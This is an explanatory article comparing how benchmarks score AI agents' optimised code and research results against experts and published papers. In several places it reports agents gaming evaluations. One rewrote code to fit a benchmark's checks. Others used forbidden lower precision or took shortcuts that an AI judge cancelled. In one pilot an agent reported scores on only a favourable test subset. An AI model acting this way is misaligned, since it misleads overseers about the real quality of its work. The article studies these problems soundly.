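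The researchers identified seven cases of shortcuts, with speed-ups as high as 492.8 times. In one representative case, the agent worked out how the benchmark checked the program and rewrote the code to suit those checks. The researchers discarded one result, a 110-fold speed-up, and reran the other six cases under stricter rules. The new speed-ups ranged from 1.0 to 13.1 times, and three were 1.2 or less.

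*PERFOPT-Bench* counts an optimisation as legitimate if it would still work on data equivalent to the benchmark's. Suppose the task is to sort exam marks, which are always whole numbers from 0 to 100. A program can count how often each mark occurs and write the marks out in order, which is much faster than comparing them. This specialised program works on any list of marks. A program that recognises the benchmark's list and prints a prepared answer would be faster still, but it would fail on another class's marks.

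Whether a program is at fault depends on what the task description says about its inputs. If the description says only "sort a list of numbers", the counting program is also at fault, because it would fail on a list containing 250. *PERFOPT-Bench* therefore recommends stating in the task description how general the solution must be, and then testing for it. In its own audit, only one performance expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and each combination attempted each task only once. The audit shows that shortcuts can produce enormous speed-ups, but not how often agents take them.

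### Other ways to set the scale

An expert's patch is only one possible reference point for a speed score. The program in the opening section originally took 12 seconds, then 4 after the expert's change and 3 after the agent's. Suppose that a set of correct AI-written solutions took between 2 and 10 seconds, and that the hardware could not do the work in less than 1 second. The table shows what the agent and the expert would score on scales corresponding to those of PerfAgent, TRACE, SOL-ExecBench and Accelerate Bench.

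| Scale | Agent (3 seconds) | Expert (4 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to the expert | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Position between the slowest and fastest AI solutions | 87.5% | 75% |
| Closeness to the hardware limit, where the fastest AI solution scores 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Share of the original running time saved | 75% | 67% |

The agent comes out ahead on all four scales because its code is faster. But the scales differ in how large they make the lead and the remaining room for improvement look, and they can rank agents differently when a benchmark averages scores over many tasks.

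**An expert's patch** ties the score to an improvement that a real project wanted and accepted, but the score doesn't show how hard the expert tried. In one GSO task, a developer had sped up the reading of image files with a simple check. The agent, running on o4-mini, rewrote the process to read only the essential information, so the running time grew in proportion to the input's size instead of its square. Shetty and colleagues call the agent's solution fundamentally superior. But the size of its lead also depends on how little the developer had changed, perhaps because the simple check was enough for the project.

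**A reference set of AI-written solutions** is cheap to collect and can cover tasks for which no expert code exists. Gong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRACE*, used one to score translations between C++, Java and Python. Each of their 1,000 tasks has about 23 correct translations, which came from 28 models. The score is the candidate's position in their range:

```
score = (slowest reference − candidate) / (slowest reference − fastest reference)
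```

Anything faster than the fastest reference also gets 100%, so the score cannot show that a new system has beaten every reference. The score also depends on the slowest reference. If the slowest AI solution in the example had taken 100 seconds instead of 10, the agent would score 99% and the expert 98%, and the gap between them would shrink from 12.5 points to one.

The AI solutions might all be slow, so Gong and colleagues compared them with human code on 50 random tasks. Two of the researchers, each with more than seven years of programming experience, wrote optimised versions. These took 2.61 seconds on average, compared with 2.63 for the fastest AI translation, which suggests that the set of AI solutions is a reasonable standard for such tasks.

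The near-tie is weaker evidence about AI and experts in general. It compares the best of about 23 AI attempts with one joint human solution. The 11 Python tasks dominate the average because they took about 10 seconds each and made up 84% of the human code's total running time. On the 18 C++ tasks, the AI translations averaged 0.53 seconds, about 6% slower than the human code's 0.50. The tasks are also short, self-contained functions, which give an expert little chance to use any knowledge they might have of a large project.

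*PerfArena* (2026) also uses AI-written references, because its researchers found no set of human solutions that fitted all their problems. They took the best solution from their own tests for each problem, language and measure of performance, then froze the set for comparison with later systems. A ratio of 1 therefore means that a system's code matches the best AI code of November 2026, not that it matches an expert's.

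**The hardware's theoretical limit** does not depend on anyone's programming skill. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, applied it to 235 tasks for graphics processors, taken from AI models. A program must carry out a certain number of operations and move a certain amount of data, and the processor has a maximum rate for each. The limit is whichever of the two would take longer at full speed:

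```
limit = larger of (operations / maximum operations per second)
              and (bytes moved / maximum bytes per second)

score = (baseline − limit) / ((candidate − limit) + (baseline − limit))
```

A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. This scoring corrects for slow starting code, which can make an ordinary speed-up look impressive. In Lin and colleagues' results, the speed-up over the supplied code was almost unrelated to how close a solution came to the limit (a correlation of 0.10). A program could be ten times faster than the supplied code and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

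The limit is only an estimate. The calculation uses the sizes of the data but ignores their contents, so it can miss savings from repeated values, and heat or power restrictions may keep a processor from reaching its maximum rates. Any result faster than the limit should prompt the researchers to check for a shortcut or an error in the estimate. The baseline is AI-written, so a score above 0.5 means that a program beat an earlier AI solution, and no point on the scale represents a human expert. Lin and colleagues may replace the baseline as better solutions appear, which would make scores from different releases hard to compare.

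Scoring against a theoretical limit doesn't prevent shortcuts either. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of the submissions from the agents that produced the baselines. The most common fault was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required. Lower precision does make a program faster, and the benchmark permits it on some tasks if the results stay within tight tolerances, so here too the task has to define which optimisations are allowed.

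*Accelerate Bench* uses **an explicit contract**. Each of its 32 tasks supplies a working scientific program and specifies the calculation to preserve, the required outputs, which part of the work is timed, and which files the agent may edit. In a simulation of air flowing around a wing, for example, the program must complete all 250 steps and save five full snapshots. The final check uses inputs that the agent has not seen. The researchers tested the checks for two tasks on 14 prepared programs. All eight invalid programs failed, and all the valid ones passed.

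The score is the share of the original running time that the agent saves, or zero if the program is wrong. Sixteen agents scored between 25.5% and 67.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest. Nearly all the difference in scores came from speed, since every agent wrote correct programs for at least 26 of the 32 tasks.

A contract makes it clearer which changes are legitimate and doesn't steer agents towards one expert's solution. But the score still depends on how well the supplied program was written, and doesn't show how much time a skilled engineer would have saved. The scale also shrinks the differences between very fast programs. On the numerical task in the opening section, the agent's code was about 20% faster than the benchmark builders' reference implementation. Both saved more than 95% of the original running time, so the agent's lead on this scale is less than one point.

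### What a faster program may cost

Even a fair and accurate speed ratio may reflect how a program was built and launched as well as its code. In *Accelerate Bench*, one unchanged program for simulating molecules ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times its original speed, depending only on how the researchers built and launched it. An agent allowed to change these settings could beat an expert's code without improving the code. But the settings explain little of the agents' actual scores on the benchmark. When the researchers measured savings against versions of the programs with tuned settings, each agent's score fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

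Programs also often gain speed by using more memory, for instance by storing results instead of recalculating them. TRACE scores time and memory separately, and the rankings can reverse. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and o3-mini both translated about 91% of the programs correctly, but Qwen scored higher on time (54.8 against 42.9) and o3-mini scored higher on memory (50.7 against 39.0). Gaining speed can also require more of other resources, as in the FrontierCS 2 task where it meant a larger circuit.

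Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that GSO does not score memory use, ease of maintenance or whether code follows the conventions of its language. They found that o4-mini often overrode a library function from a separate start-up file to handle one narrow case, instead of improving the function itself. GSO's held-out tests catch such a patch if it fails to speed up other inputs. A patch that passes counts as much as a clean solution, although the next programmer to edit the function may not know the override exists.

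An expert's patch can also have benefits that the speed ratio doesn't measure. In one GSO task, o4-mini sped up a sorting operation by having it work with whole-number codes instead of text. The human developer had reorganised code that several sorting operations shared, which sped them all up. A speed ratio for the one operation doesn't include the gains in the others.

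## When agents beat the code researchers published, what have they improved?

A benchmark that scores several properties can catch some drawbacks that a speed ratio misses. FrontierCS 2, which Mang and colleagues published in October 2026, does this with code from computer-science papers. Its 48 tasks cover 13 fields, from databases and cryptography to robotics. To pass a task, an agent has to beat the researchers' code on speed and on whatever else the task measures, such as accuracy, memory or image quality. Some of the winning code is clearly better than the researchers' code, but some only trades one good property for another.

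### Building a task by deletion

All but one of the tasks start from code that researchers released with a paper. The benchmark's builders delete the part that implements the paper's main contribution and leave everything that part depends on in place. The deleted code becomes the reference implementation, and the agent has to write something better.

An earlier and less demanding benchmark, *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), removed functions from papers' code and tested whether agents could replace them. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass rate of 36.5% with one function missing and 9.6% with two.

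One FrontierCS 2 task comes from *SVG-EAR* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for making AI video generation faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, a step that compares every small piece of the video, called a token, with every other. Wan2.2, one of the models in the paper, divides a video into 75,600 tokens, so a full comparison involves 5.7 billion pairs. SVG-EAR groups similar tokens into clusters, computes about a quarter of the pairs exactly and estimates the rest from the clusters' averages. It uses exact calculation where it predicts that doing so would avoid the most error for the amount of computation required.

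The builders deleted the code that averages the clusters, chooses which pairs of clusters to compute exactly, and does the computation. The agent receives a repository that still declares and calls the missing functions, and it may edit only the files that contained them. It has five hours and can submit a patch at any time. The limit is 25 submissions on this task and ranges from 3 to 100 on the others.

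A separate program, the judge, runs each patch on a development set of workloads and returns a score and the number of workloads that met each limit. Only the judge has the reference implementation, its scores, the grading code and a final set of held-out tests. On most tasks, the held-out tests add new random seeds, queries or input graphs. The agent has no internet access, so it cannot download the authors' code. At the end, the agent names one patch as final, and only that patch counts.

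The builders set the limits by running the authors' code on the paper's own workloads. These are the limits for the video task:

| Measure | What it captures | Limit for the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time to generate a clip | At most 0.96 times the reference's |
| PSNR | Pixel-by-pixel closeness to the video that full attention would produce | Within 0.25 decibels of the reference's |
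| SSIM | Similarity of local patterns to that video | Within 0.01 of the reference's |
| LPIPS | A neural network's estimate of the visible difference from that video | Within 0.005 of the reference's |

PSNR is logarithmic, so a drop of 0.25 decibels means about 6% more squared error. Mang and colleagues say code beats the reference on a measure if it meets the limit for that measure. Code can therefore "beat" the reference on PSNR while being slightly less faithful.

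The latency limit also gives some protection against memorised answers. An agent that reproduced the authors' code from memory would fail, because the limit is 4% below the time that code takes to run. Remembering the paper could still help an agent get started.

### A pass and a final score

A run passes only if the final patch beats the reference on every measure and every held-out workload. To see what this rule selects, suppose the authors' code takes 1,000 seconds per clip and has a PSNR of 25 decibels. Four candidates all meet the SSIM and LPIPS limits:

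| Candidate | Seconds | PSNR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' code, restored | 1,000 | 25.0 | Fails on latency |
| A little faster, a little less faithful | 950 | 24.8 | Passes |
| Twice as fast | 500 | 24.7 | Fails on PSNR |
| Much more faithful | 1,000 | 27.0 | Fails on latency |

Many users would prefer the version that is twice as fast to the one that passes.

The rule is also demanding because a run has to meet 40 limits, one for each of four measures on each of ten clips. If it had an independent 95% chance of meeting each limit, it would pass only 13% of the time. In practice the chance would be higher, because code that is fast on one clip is usually fast on the next. But an otherwise excellent patch can still fail because of one unusual clip.

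The judge also gives each run a final score from 0 to 100, on a scale that differs by task. This score combines the measures, so a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another.

Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents on 48 tasks. Each agent attempted each task once, so luck affects individual results. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 32 tasks that at least one agent passed, and all 12 agents failed the remaining 16.

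Most runs with a higher final score than the reference still failed because they missed at least one limit. Some runs passed with a final score no higher than the reference's. A headline figure for how often AI beats published researchers would therefore probably be much higher if it counted final scores instead of passes.

By December the public ranking had grown to 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Opus 5.5 still led with 28 passes, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with 26 each. This two-task lead is small, given that Argon had passed fewer than 24 in the original evaluation, where two of its failures were runs the provider refused to complete.

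A third measure, the FrontierCS Capabilities Index, uses a statistical model to place agents and tasks on one scale, based on which limits each run met and how far its final score was from the reference's. An agent ten points higher has about 2.7 times the odds of beating the reference on any given measure, other things being equal. The median task is about level with the strongest agent, so that agent would pass it about half the time. The researchers have no position on the scale because their code is the reference, so this result doesn't support Faisal's conclusion that agents already work at the level of researchers on such tasks.

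### How much accuracy is a speed-up worth?

The KV Compaction task shows how a final score can rise while the code gets worse in one respect. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token it has read. For a long text, this KV cache can take up many gigabytes. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, replace it with a much smaller one that has nearly the same effect on the model's later calculations. On some texts they shrink the cache 50-fold with little loss of quality.

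The FrontierCS 2 task scores the agent's version by how many questions a model answers correctly about 24 articles, and by how long the compaction takes:

```
article score = accuracy × (0.75 + 0.25 × e)
e             = 0.5 + log10(r) / 6,  kept between 0 and 1
final score   = 100 × average of the article scores
```

Here *r* is the agent's speed-up over the reference, with a deduction if its compacted cache is larger. If the agent's code is exactly as fast as the reference, *r* is 1, *e* is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.875. An accuracy of 80% then gives a score of 70. The table shows the accuracy needed for the same score at other speeds, with the cache size unchanged.

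| Speed relative to reference | e | Multiplier | Accuracy needed for a score of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.33 | 0.833 | 84.0% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.875 | 80.0% |
| Twice | 0.55 | 0.888 | 78.9% |
| Ten times | 0.67 | 0.917 | 76.4% |
| 1,000 times | 1.00 | 1.000 | 70.0% |

An agent that made compaction ten times faster could let accuracy fall from 80% to about 76% without lowering its score. In one of the paper's tests, each text has about 18 questions. If each of the 24 articles has as many, the faster version would lead to about 16 more wrong answers.

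Whether to accept less accuracy for more speed depends on the job. A chat service that compacts conversations all day might welcome the trade. Zweiger and colleagues also tested their method on sets of patient records, with 100 questions for each set. Someone who compacts such records once and consults them repeatedly would rather wait longer for the compaction and get the right answers. The formula gives speed and accuracy the same relative weight in both cases.

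Faisal also mentions an Opus 5.5 run that had the highest overall score on its task but failed on two of 24 test articles. He calls it a database task, but it was probably KV Compaction, given the 24 articles.

When a score multiplies two results, systems with the same score can differ in important ways. In Progent, a task about protecting AI agents from attack, each suite's score is the share of useful work done under attack times the share of attacked episodes without a breach. A system that completes 90% of the work and stops 70% of the attacks scores 63. A system that completes 70% of the work and stops 90% of the attacks gets the same score, although it has only a third as many breaches.

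### A faster circuit that takes more space

Mang and colleagues read the agents' patches for three tasks to see what had changed. In one, the agent redesigned part of BBQ, a circuit that selects which waiting packet a network switch or network card sends next. It must do this millions of times a second. BBQ runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for different jobs. It uses a tree of bits to mark which priorities have packets waiting, and a counter for each bit shows when to clear it.

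On smaller trees, those counters limit the published circuit's performance. The circuit reads a counter from memory, then checks whether the preceding operation has changed it. Gemini 4 Argon's version makes this check during the read, so little work remains when the value arrives. Claude Opus 5.5's version moves all the counters from memory into registers (small, fast stores inside the circuit) and updates a whole level of the tree in one clock cycle.

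Both versions pass, and both handle more operations per second than the reference circuit on every tree in the tests. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only other agent to pass. Opus 5.5's circuit has the highest final score, but on the largest tree it also uses more lookup tables, the basic building blocks of an FPGA, than any other passing circuit. Moving the counters into registers was not enough alone, since other agents did the same and ended up slower than the reference circuit on that tree.

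Its design also doesn't support trees as large as those BBQ was built for. The held-out tests include a larger tree than the agent sees during development, but not one large enough for this limitation to cause a failure.

Argon's circuit is the clearer engineering gain, because it is faster at roughly the same size and keeps BBQ's memory layout. Opus 5.5's circuit is better for someone who has spare room on the chip and needs only a limited number of priorities. It is not a replacement for someone who chose BBQ to handle very large trees.

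### A better idea with an ordinary score

QuarterPIR, another of the three tasks, concerns private information retrieval, a way to read one entry of a database without the server learning which one. The client first builds a compact summary of the database, after which each lookup takes one short request and one short reply. After a lookup, the client refreshes part of its summary and needs one number from the server to correct it. If the client asked for that number alone, the server would learn where the previous lookup went, so in the published version the server sends one number for every group of entries and the client ignores the rest.

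Muse Wonder 1.0 found a way to send just two numbers instead. The client already has a value for every group, and it knows the only two groups where its value could differ from the server's. Two well-chosen checksums are enough to work out two unknown numbers. Here is a simplified version with four groups, whose values on the server are 3, 5, 2 and 7:

```
plain sum:     3 + 5 + 2 + 7           = 17
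weighted sum:  1×3 + 2×5 + 3×2 + 4×7   = 47
```

Suppose the client is sure of groups 1 and 3 (3 and 2) but not of groups 2 and 4. It subtracts what it knows from both sums:

```
x + y   = 17 − 3 − 2        = 12
2x + 4y = 47 − 1×3 − 3×2    = 38
```

The only solution is *x* = 5 and *y* = 7. The server sends the same two sums whichever groups are in doubt, so the exchange reveals nothing to it. With a thousand groups, it would still send two numbers instead of a thousand. The same construction lets some disk arrays rebuild two failed disks.

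Faisal reports that this made lookups 27% smaller. Most agents passed the task, but no other passing agent reduced the size nearly as much. A pass counts the same whether a run saves a few bytes or hundreds, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which saved far less, had a slightly higher final score. Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the patches.

This is the strongest win in the case studies. The patch also beat the reference on every timing and on client memory, and it left privacy unchanged. The saving comes from sending fewer numbers, so it doesn't depend on a particular machine. Anyone comparing agents by either measure would have missed the saving.

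### An improvement that fails

No agent passed the video task, although most runs were faster than the published code on every clip. GPT-6 Astra came closest to passing. Its code keeps the published design but measures the error of the estimates instead of predicting it. Every few steps, it computes attention exactly for a small sample of tokens and tests how well several smaller budgets would have reproduced the result. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that calculate attention), it then uses the smallest budget that keeps the error within a set bound.

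Astra also corrected a bias in the authors' estimates. Mang and colleagues don't describe the bias in detail, but it probably comes from averaging. Attention gives each token a weight equal to the exponential of its score. Two tokens with scores of 0 and 2 have a total weight of 1 + 7.4 = 8.4. If both get the average score of 1, the total is only 2 × 2.7 = 5.4. Estimating from averages therefore gives the skipped tokens too little weight.

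Astra's code was faster than the reference on every clip and, on average, its videos were closer to those made with full attention. The code still failed because two clips did not meet the limits on image quality.

A video can miss those limits without looking bad. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all compare the video with the one that full attention would have produced, so they are similarity metrics applied to the program's output instead of its text. Zhou and colleagues also used VBench, which can rate a video without comparing it to another. When they generated videos from text with Wan2.2, the method with the lowest PSNR of the five they tested (19.5) had the highest VBench score for image quality, 0.712, compared with 0.706 for full attention. These differences are small and come from 50 samples, but they don't suggest that a lower PSNR makes a video look worse.

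It is still reasonable to require similar output here. People who speed up a model usually want the same output sooner, and a good average can hide one clip that has changed completely. But someone who generates videos in bulk would probably choose Astra's version over the published one after looking at the two clips that failed. The benchmark records Astra's version as a failure, but it would have passed a run that was 4% faster and slightly less faithful on every clip.

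### Were the authors trying to win?

The obvious objection to these comparisons is that the researchers didn't know their code would be competing with an agent's. Researchers write code to show that an idea works, and they may stop optimising once the experiments show it. The agent's only task is to raise its score, and the judge grades its attempts as it goes. The agent also starts with the researchers' formulation of the problem and a working system with one part missing.

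Some of the code supports this objection. Zweiger and colleagues call their slowest variants "unoptimized" and expect that others could make one stage substantially faster. Their variants also differ in speed. On a text of 60,000 tokens, the reported stage times add up to about 12 minutes for the most accurate variant and 15 seconds for the fastest. If a benchmark used the slowest variant as its reference, an agent could raise its score by switching to the fastest one, as long as accuracy didn't fall from 80% to below about 74%.

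Other references are harder to beat. Zhou and colleagues wrote a custom routine for their error estimates that runs up to 13.7 times as fast as an ordinary version. Another task uses a design that its authors entered in a championship for branch prediction, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next. They were presumably trying to get the best score they could. The objection is therefore stronger for some tasks than for others, and a single pass rate for all 48 doesn't show that difference.

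The main reply is that the builders took the workloads from the papers. The video paper reports speed, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and the KV paper's central result is the trade-off between compaction time and accuracy. An agent that wins on these measures has beaten the researchers by standards they chose. The people who set the limits for the video task also knew the code well, since Qiuyang Mang is a lead author of both the video paper and the benchmark.

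However, choosing a measure doesn't determine where to set the limit. The video paper offers users a choice of speed and fidelity, and the task compares agents with only one of those choices. The paper's faster setting, Turbo, cuts the time to generate a video from text by about 9%, but its PSNR is 1.1 decibels lower, its SSIM is 0.027 lower and its LPIPS is 0.021 higher. By these averages, Turbo would meet the benchmark's limit on latency and miss all three limits on image quality.

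This reply shows that the contest isn't arbitrary, but not that the two sides compete on equal terms. A pass shows that the published code could be improved for the purpose its authors described. To find out whether an agent is better at this than the authors, someone would have to give the authors the same five hours, limits and feedback. They might find the easy savings themselves, or never think of the two checksums.

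None of this matters much to someone who wants to use the software. Muse Wonder's shorter replies and Argon's faster circuit are real engineering gains, however hard the original authors tried. Faisal describes the agents as rebuilding known contributions instead of inventing new ones. That understates what they did with the checksums, although the technique was already in use elsewhere. A research project takes more than improving one component. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found early evidence in two case studies that agents can do the engineering but struggle with other critical parts of the work.

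The remaining passes are harder to judge, because a patch can meet every limit and still have a drawback like the extra size of Opus 5.5's circuit. Mang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of this kind should report such drawbacks with each pass. For BBQ, that would mean listing the number of lookup tables and the largest tree the design can handle alongside its speed.

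## Does beating a published result show a better method?

Some benchmarks compare an agent's result with a number printed in a paper, whereas Mang and colleagues ran the authors' code alongside the agent's in FrontierCS 2. Besides the method itself, a printed number depends on how carefully the authors tuned the method, how much computing power they had and exactly which data they tested it on. An agent can win because of a difference in any of these three.

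### A contest with the method hidden

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) consists of 90 machine-learning tasks based on papers in Nature-family journals. The researchers started with about 5,500 papers from 2022 to 2025. A language model did most of the sorting, and people confirmed the important corrections. A paper qualified only if its data were public and it claimed the best result so far on a measure of quality that a program could calculate. In one task, the agent has to find cancer genes in biological networks, and in another, predict the product of a chemical reaction.

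The agent receives the data and a description of the problem, but not the name of the paper or its method. It may still remember the paper from its training. It has four hours, no web search and at most one graphics processor. It can submit predictions any number of times, and the benchmark returns their exact score on the final test data each time. After the run, an AI judge looks for shortcuts, such as invented predictions or answers recovered from a leak in the data, and cancels the score if it finds one.

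### How one threshold treats different metrics

The tasks use 81 different main metrics, so *NatureBench* converts each result to a relative gap:

```
g = direction × (agent's value − published value) / |published value|
```

The direction is +1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower ones are. A gap of at least 0 counts as matching the published result, and a gap above 0.1 counts as surpassing it. If a task has several datasets, its gap is the average of their gaps.

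The size of the gap depends on whether the authors reported accuracy or error. The table shows three improvements of one percentage point, each expressed as a rise in accuracy and as a fall in error (1 minus accuracy).

| Published accuracy | Agent's accuracy | g from accuracy | g from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

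In the first row, the agent makes a fifth fewer errors than the published method. This easily surpasses the published result if the paper reported error, but the same predictions only match it if the paper reported accuracy. In the last row, reporting accuracy favors the agent instead.

Some published accuracies are too high for any agent to count as surpassing them. A perfect score is 1, so the largest possible relative gap over a published accuracy *p* is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which exceeds 0.1 only if *p* is below 1/1.1, or about 0.909. The chemistry task is just under that limit, with a published accuracy of 0.908. To count as surpassing it, an agent would need more than 0.9988, which means eliminating almost 99% of the remaining errors. The published method was only 2.4% better than a strong baseline with an accuracy of 0.887, and an agent that improved on the published method by the same percentage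 would only count as matching it.

The matching threshold is less sensitive to whether *g* is calculated from accuracy or error, because on a single dataset its sign is the same either way. But the choice can still change the outcome when gaps are averaged over datasets. Suppose an agent raises accuracy from 0.95 to 0.96 on one dataset but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.58 on another. Calculated from accuracy, the two gaps average −0.011, so the agent falls short of the published result. Calculated from error, they average +0.075, so it matches.

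When lower values are better, the gap also has no lower limit. If a published error is 0.001 and the agent's is 0.005, *g* is −4. Claude Opus 4.7 had a median gap of −0.007 over the 90 tasks but a mean of −4.54, because a few tasks had very large negative gaps. *NatureBench* therefore uses the shares of tasks matched and surpassed as its main results.

With a second reference point, a score is the same whether it is calculated from accuracy or from error. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of scale as RE-Bench. A *trivial predictor*, such as one that always gives the most common answer, scores 0 and the published method scores 1. A result's position on this scale is its *strength*. Suppose the trivial predictor is right 80% of the time, the published method 95% and the agent 96%. The agent's strength is then (96 −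 80)/(95 − 80), or about 1.07. Like RE-Bench's scale, this one is unreliable when the two reference points are close together.

### Results in mid-2026

Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve agents. It beat the published result on 16 of the 90 tasks (17.8%) and matched or beat it on 43 (47.8%). GPT-5.5 beat it on 13 and matched or beat it on 40. The weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, beat it on one. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, would probably do better.

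The 10% threshold may explain some of the difference between the two rates. On the five relational reasoning tasks, every agent matched at least one published result, but no agent surpassed any of them. That could happen if the published values were already close to their maximum, though five tasks are too few to be sure.

The AI judge cancelled 34 of the 1,080 runs, including 13 by GPT-5.5. *NatureBench* counts these as failures. GPT-5.5 matched the published result on 53% of the 76 tasks where it had a valid score, a higher rate than Opus 4.7's. But GPT-5.5 may have taken shortcuts mainly on the tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, in which case the 53% overstates its ability. The judge is a Claude model. It cancelled no runs by the two Claude agents, but it also cancelled none by three agents from other companies.

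### Are the published numbers sound targets?

A published number is a fair target only if the published method can reach it on the benchmark's version of the data. To check this, the researchers gave two agents the original papers and told them to reproduce the methods. The check exposed serious defects in 45 tasks, which the researchers dropped.

Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result or beat it on 30 of the remaining 90 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. Both models did so on 16 tasks, where the median gap was −0.0026 and 90% of gaps were within 0.031 of zero.

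This is good evidence that those 16 targets are about right, although the selection excludes any run that fell more than 5% short. The evidence is weaker for the 55 tasks on which neither agent succeeded. *NatureBench* attributes most of the failures to limited time and computing power, or to agents simplifying the method. That is plausible, but an agent would also fail if the target were too high.

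Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 41 tasks when it worked without the papers and chose its own method, compared with 30 when it had the papers. It did worse with the papers mainly because following them faithfully often required heavier training. Many authors evidently had more computing power than the contest allows, so an agent can score below a published result without having a worse method.

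A task based on a DNA model shows the disadvantage. The authors trained their model on a large collection of DNA before adapting it to specific problems. GPT-5.5 trained models from scratch, and its 258 submissions only reduced its shortfall from 41% to 14%.

However, the repeated scoring favours the agent. It sees its exact test score after each submission and keeps the best one, so part of its result may be luck. *NatureBench* reviewed the riskiest tasks and found that frequent submissions were nearly always legitimate attempts to improve, but picking the best of many scores creates this bias even without cheating.

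*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis et al., 2026) avoided the problem by hiding the final test cases for 26 engineering tasks. Models scored on average 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on those they could test against. The gap may be different on *NatureBench*, because some of *OWE-Bench*'s hidden cases were deliberately unlike the visible ones. Cole and colleagues also found that choosing among eight attempts by their scores on the visible cases brought only about half the gain of choosing by the final score, the kind of score a *NatureBench* agent can see.

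A published number can also be too easy a target. Ellington and colleagues collected 36 tasks from papers in the Nature, Science and Cell journal families that introduced deep-learning methods. They asked Claude Opus 5 for a reasonable baseline and gave its script 30 minutes to run, without a graphics processor or any pretrained model. Claude got no feedback from the test data. On the median task, its solution closed 95.5% of the gap between the trivial predictor's score and the published method's, and on 12 of the 36 tasks it matched or beat the published method.

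These figures leave out 23 of the 180 attempts, which produced no usable predictions. Counting them as zero lowers the mean strength from 85.7% to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. The agent could also read the published score for most tasks, though knowing the score doesn't provide the predictions needed to reach it. In the 12 papers that the agent matched or beat, the deep-learning method was apparently not needed to reach the reported score. Beating such a score is weak evidence that an agent has found an unusually good method.

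### Starting from the best published model

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents AGENT4SCI, a test of AI agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, with subjects from forest carbon to dark matter. The agent starts with the paper, the data and working code for the best available model. It has 12 hours and eight powerful graphics processors to improve the model, without seeing the test data. A second agent scores the final model, and a third checks the record for misconduct.

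The researchers added these safeguards after a pilot study with the original code, in which the agent gamed the evaluation on five of the 12 tasks, for instance by reporting its score on only a favourable part of the test set. In the main study, the auditor flagged no runs. Auditors from three model families then rechecked half of the runs and also flagged none.

On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the published model. The average improvement was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for GPT-5.4.

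These results look much better than those of *NatureBench*. Newer models don't explain the difference, because two of the four models were tested on both benchmarks. The table applies the *NatureBench* thresholds to those two models' AGENT4SCI results.

| Model | NatureBench: at least matched | NatureBench: over 10% better | AGENT4SCI: better than published model | AGENT4SCI: over 10% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
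| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 12.2% | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 8.9% | 80% | 15% |

Much of the difference comes from the starting point. A *NatureBench* agent has to build a method from scratch to reach a gap of zero, whereas an AGENT4SCI agent could reach it by returning the published model it was given. Even so, GPT-5.4 finished below zero on four benchmarks, presumably because changes that helped on the data it could see didn't help on the test data. The two tests are more similar at the 10% threshold, because an AGENT4SCI agent has to improve on the published model to reach it.

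AGENT4SCI agents also had 96 processor-hours per run, generally on faster processors, compared with at most four in *NatureBench*. Zhong and colleagues selected only benchmarks that had room for improvement and on which the published model could train in under six hours on one processor. An agent could therefore try many variations. The claim that agents improved on the published result on every benchmark is based on the best of four agents for each one.

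The gains behind these averages vary widely between benchmarks. Two of the 20 account for more than half of Opus 4.6's total gain, and its median gain is 5.6%. One is Mars-Bench, which includes a task to detect cones in images of Mars. Opus replaced the published detector with another standard one, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. On ProteinGym, the agents started from the top method on a public ranking, and the best of them gained only 1.1%. Sixteen of the 20 benchmarks come from conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where the data is usually the main contribution, so the authors may have had less reason to perfect a model.

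EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a similar test, with one run per task, in which Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution by more than five points on 72 tasks. The article doesn't explain how the expert solutions were chosen, so it's unclear how strong they were.

### When the same model gets a different score

Zhong and colleagues reran each published model in their own set-up and compared the agents with that result rather than the printed one. For six of the 20 benchmarks, the new result differed from the printed one by more than random variation would explain.

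The largest difference was on GTPBD, a benchmark for outlining terraced fields in satellite images. The paper reports a score of 57.16, but the rerun scored 69.87. Licensing restrictions had removed the images from five countries, which included the most difficult terrain. The rerun's score is 22% higher than the published one, so it would count as surpassing the paper even though the model had not improved. The agents' best real gain on this benchmark was 5.5%.

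On MassSpecGym, a molecule identification task, the score rose from 14.64 to 16.14 after the researchers changed the rule for choosing which saved version of the model to use. This 10.2% increase was just enough to beat the paper's score.

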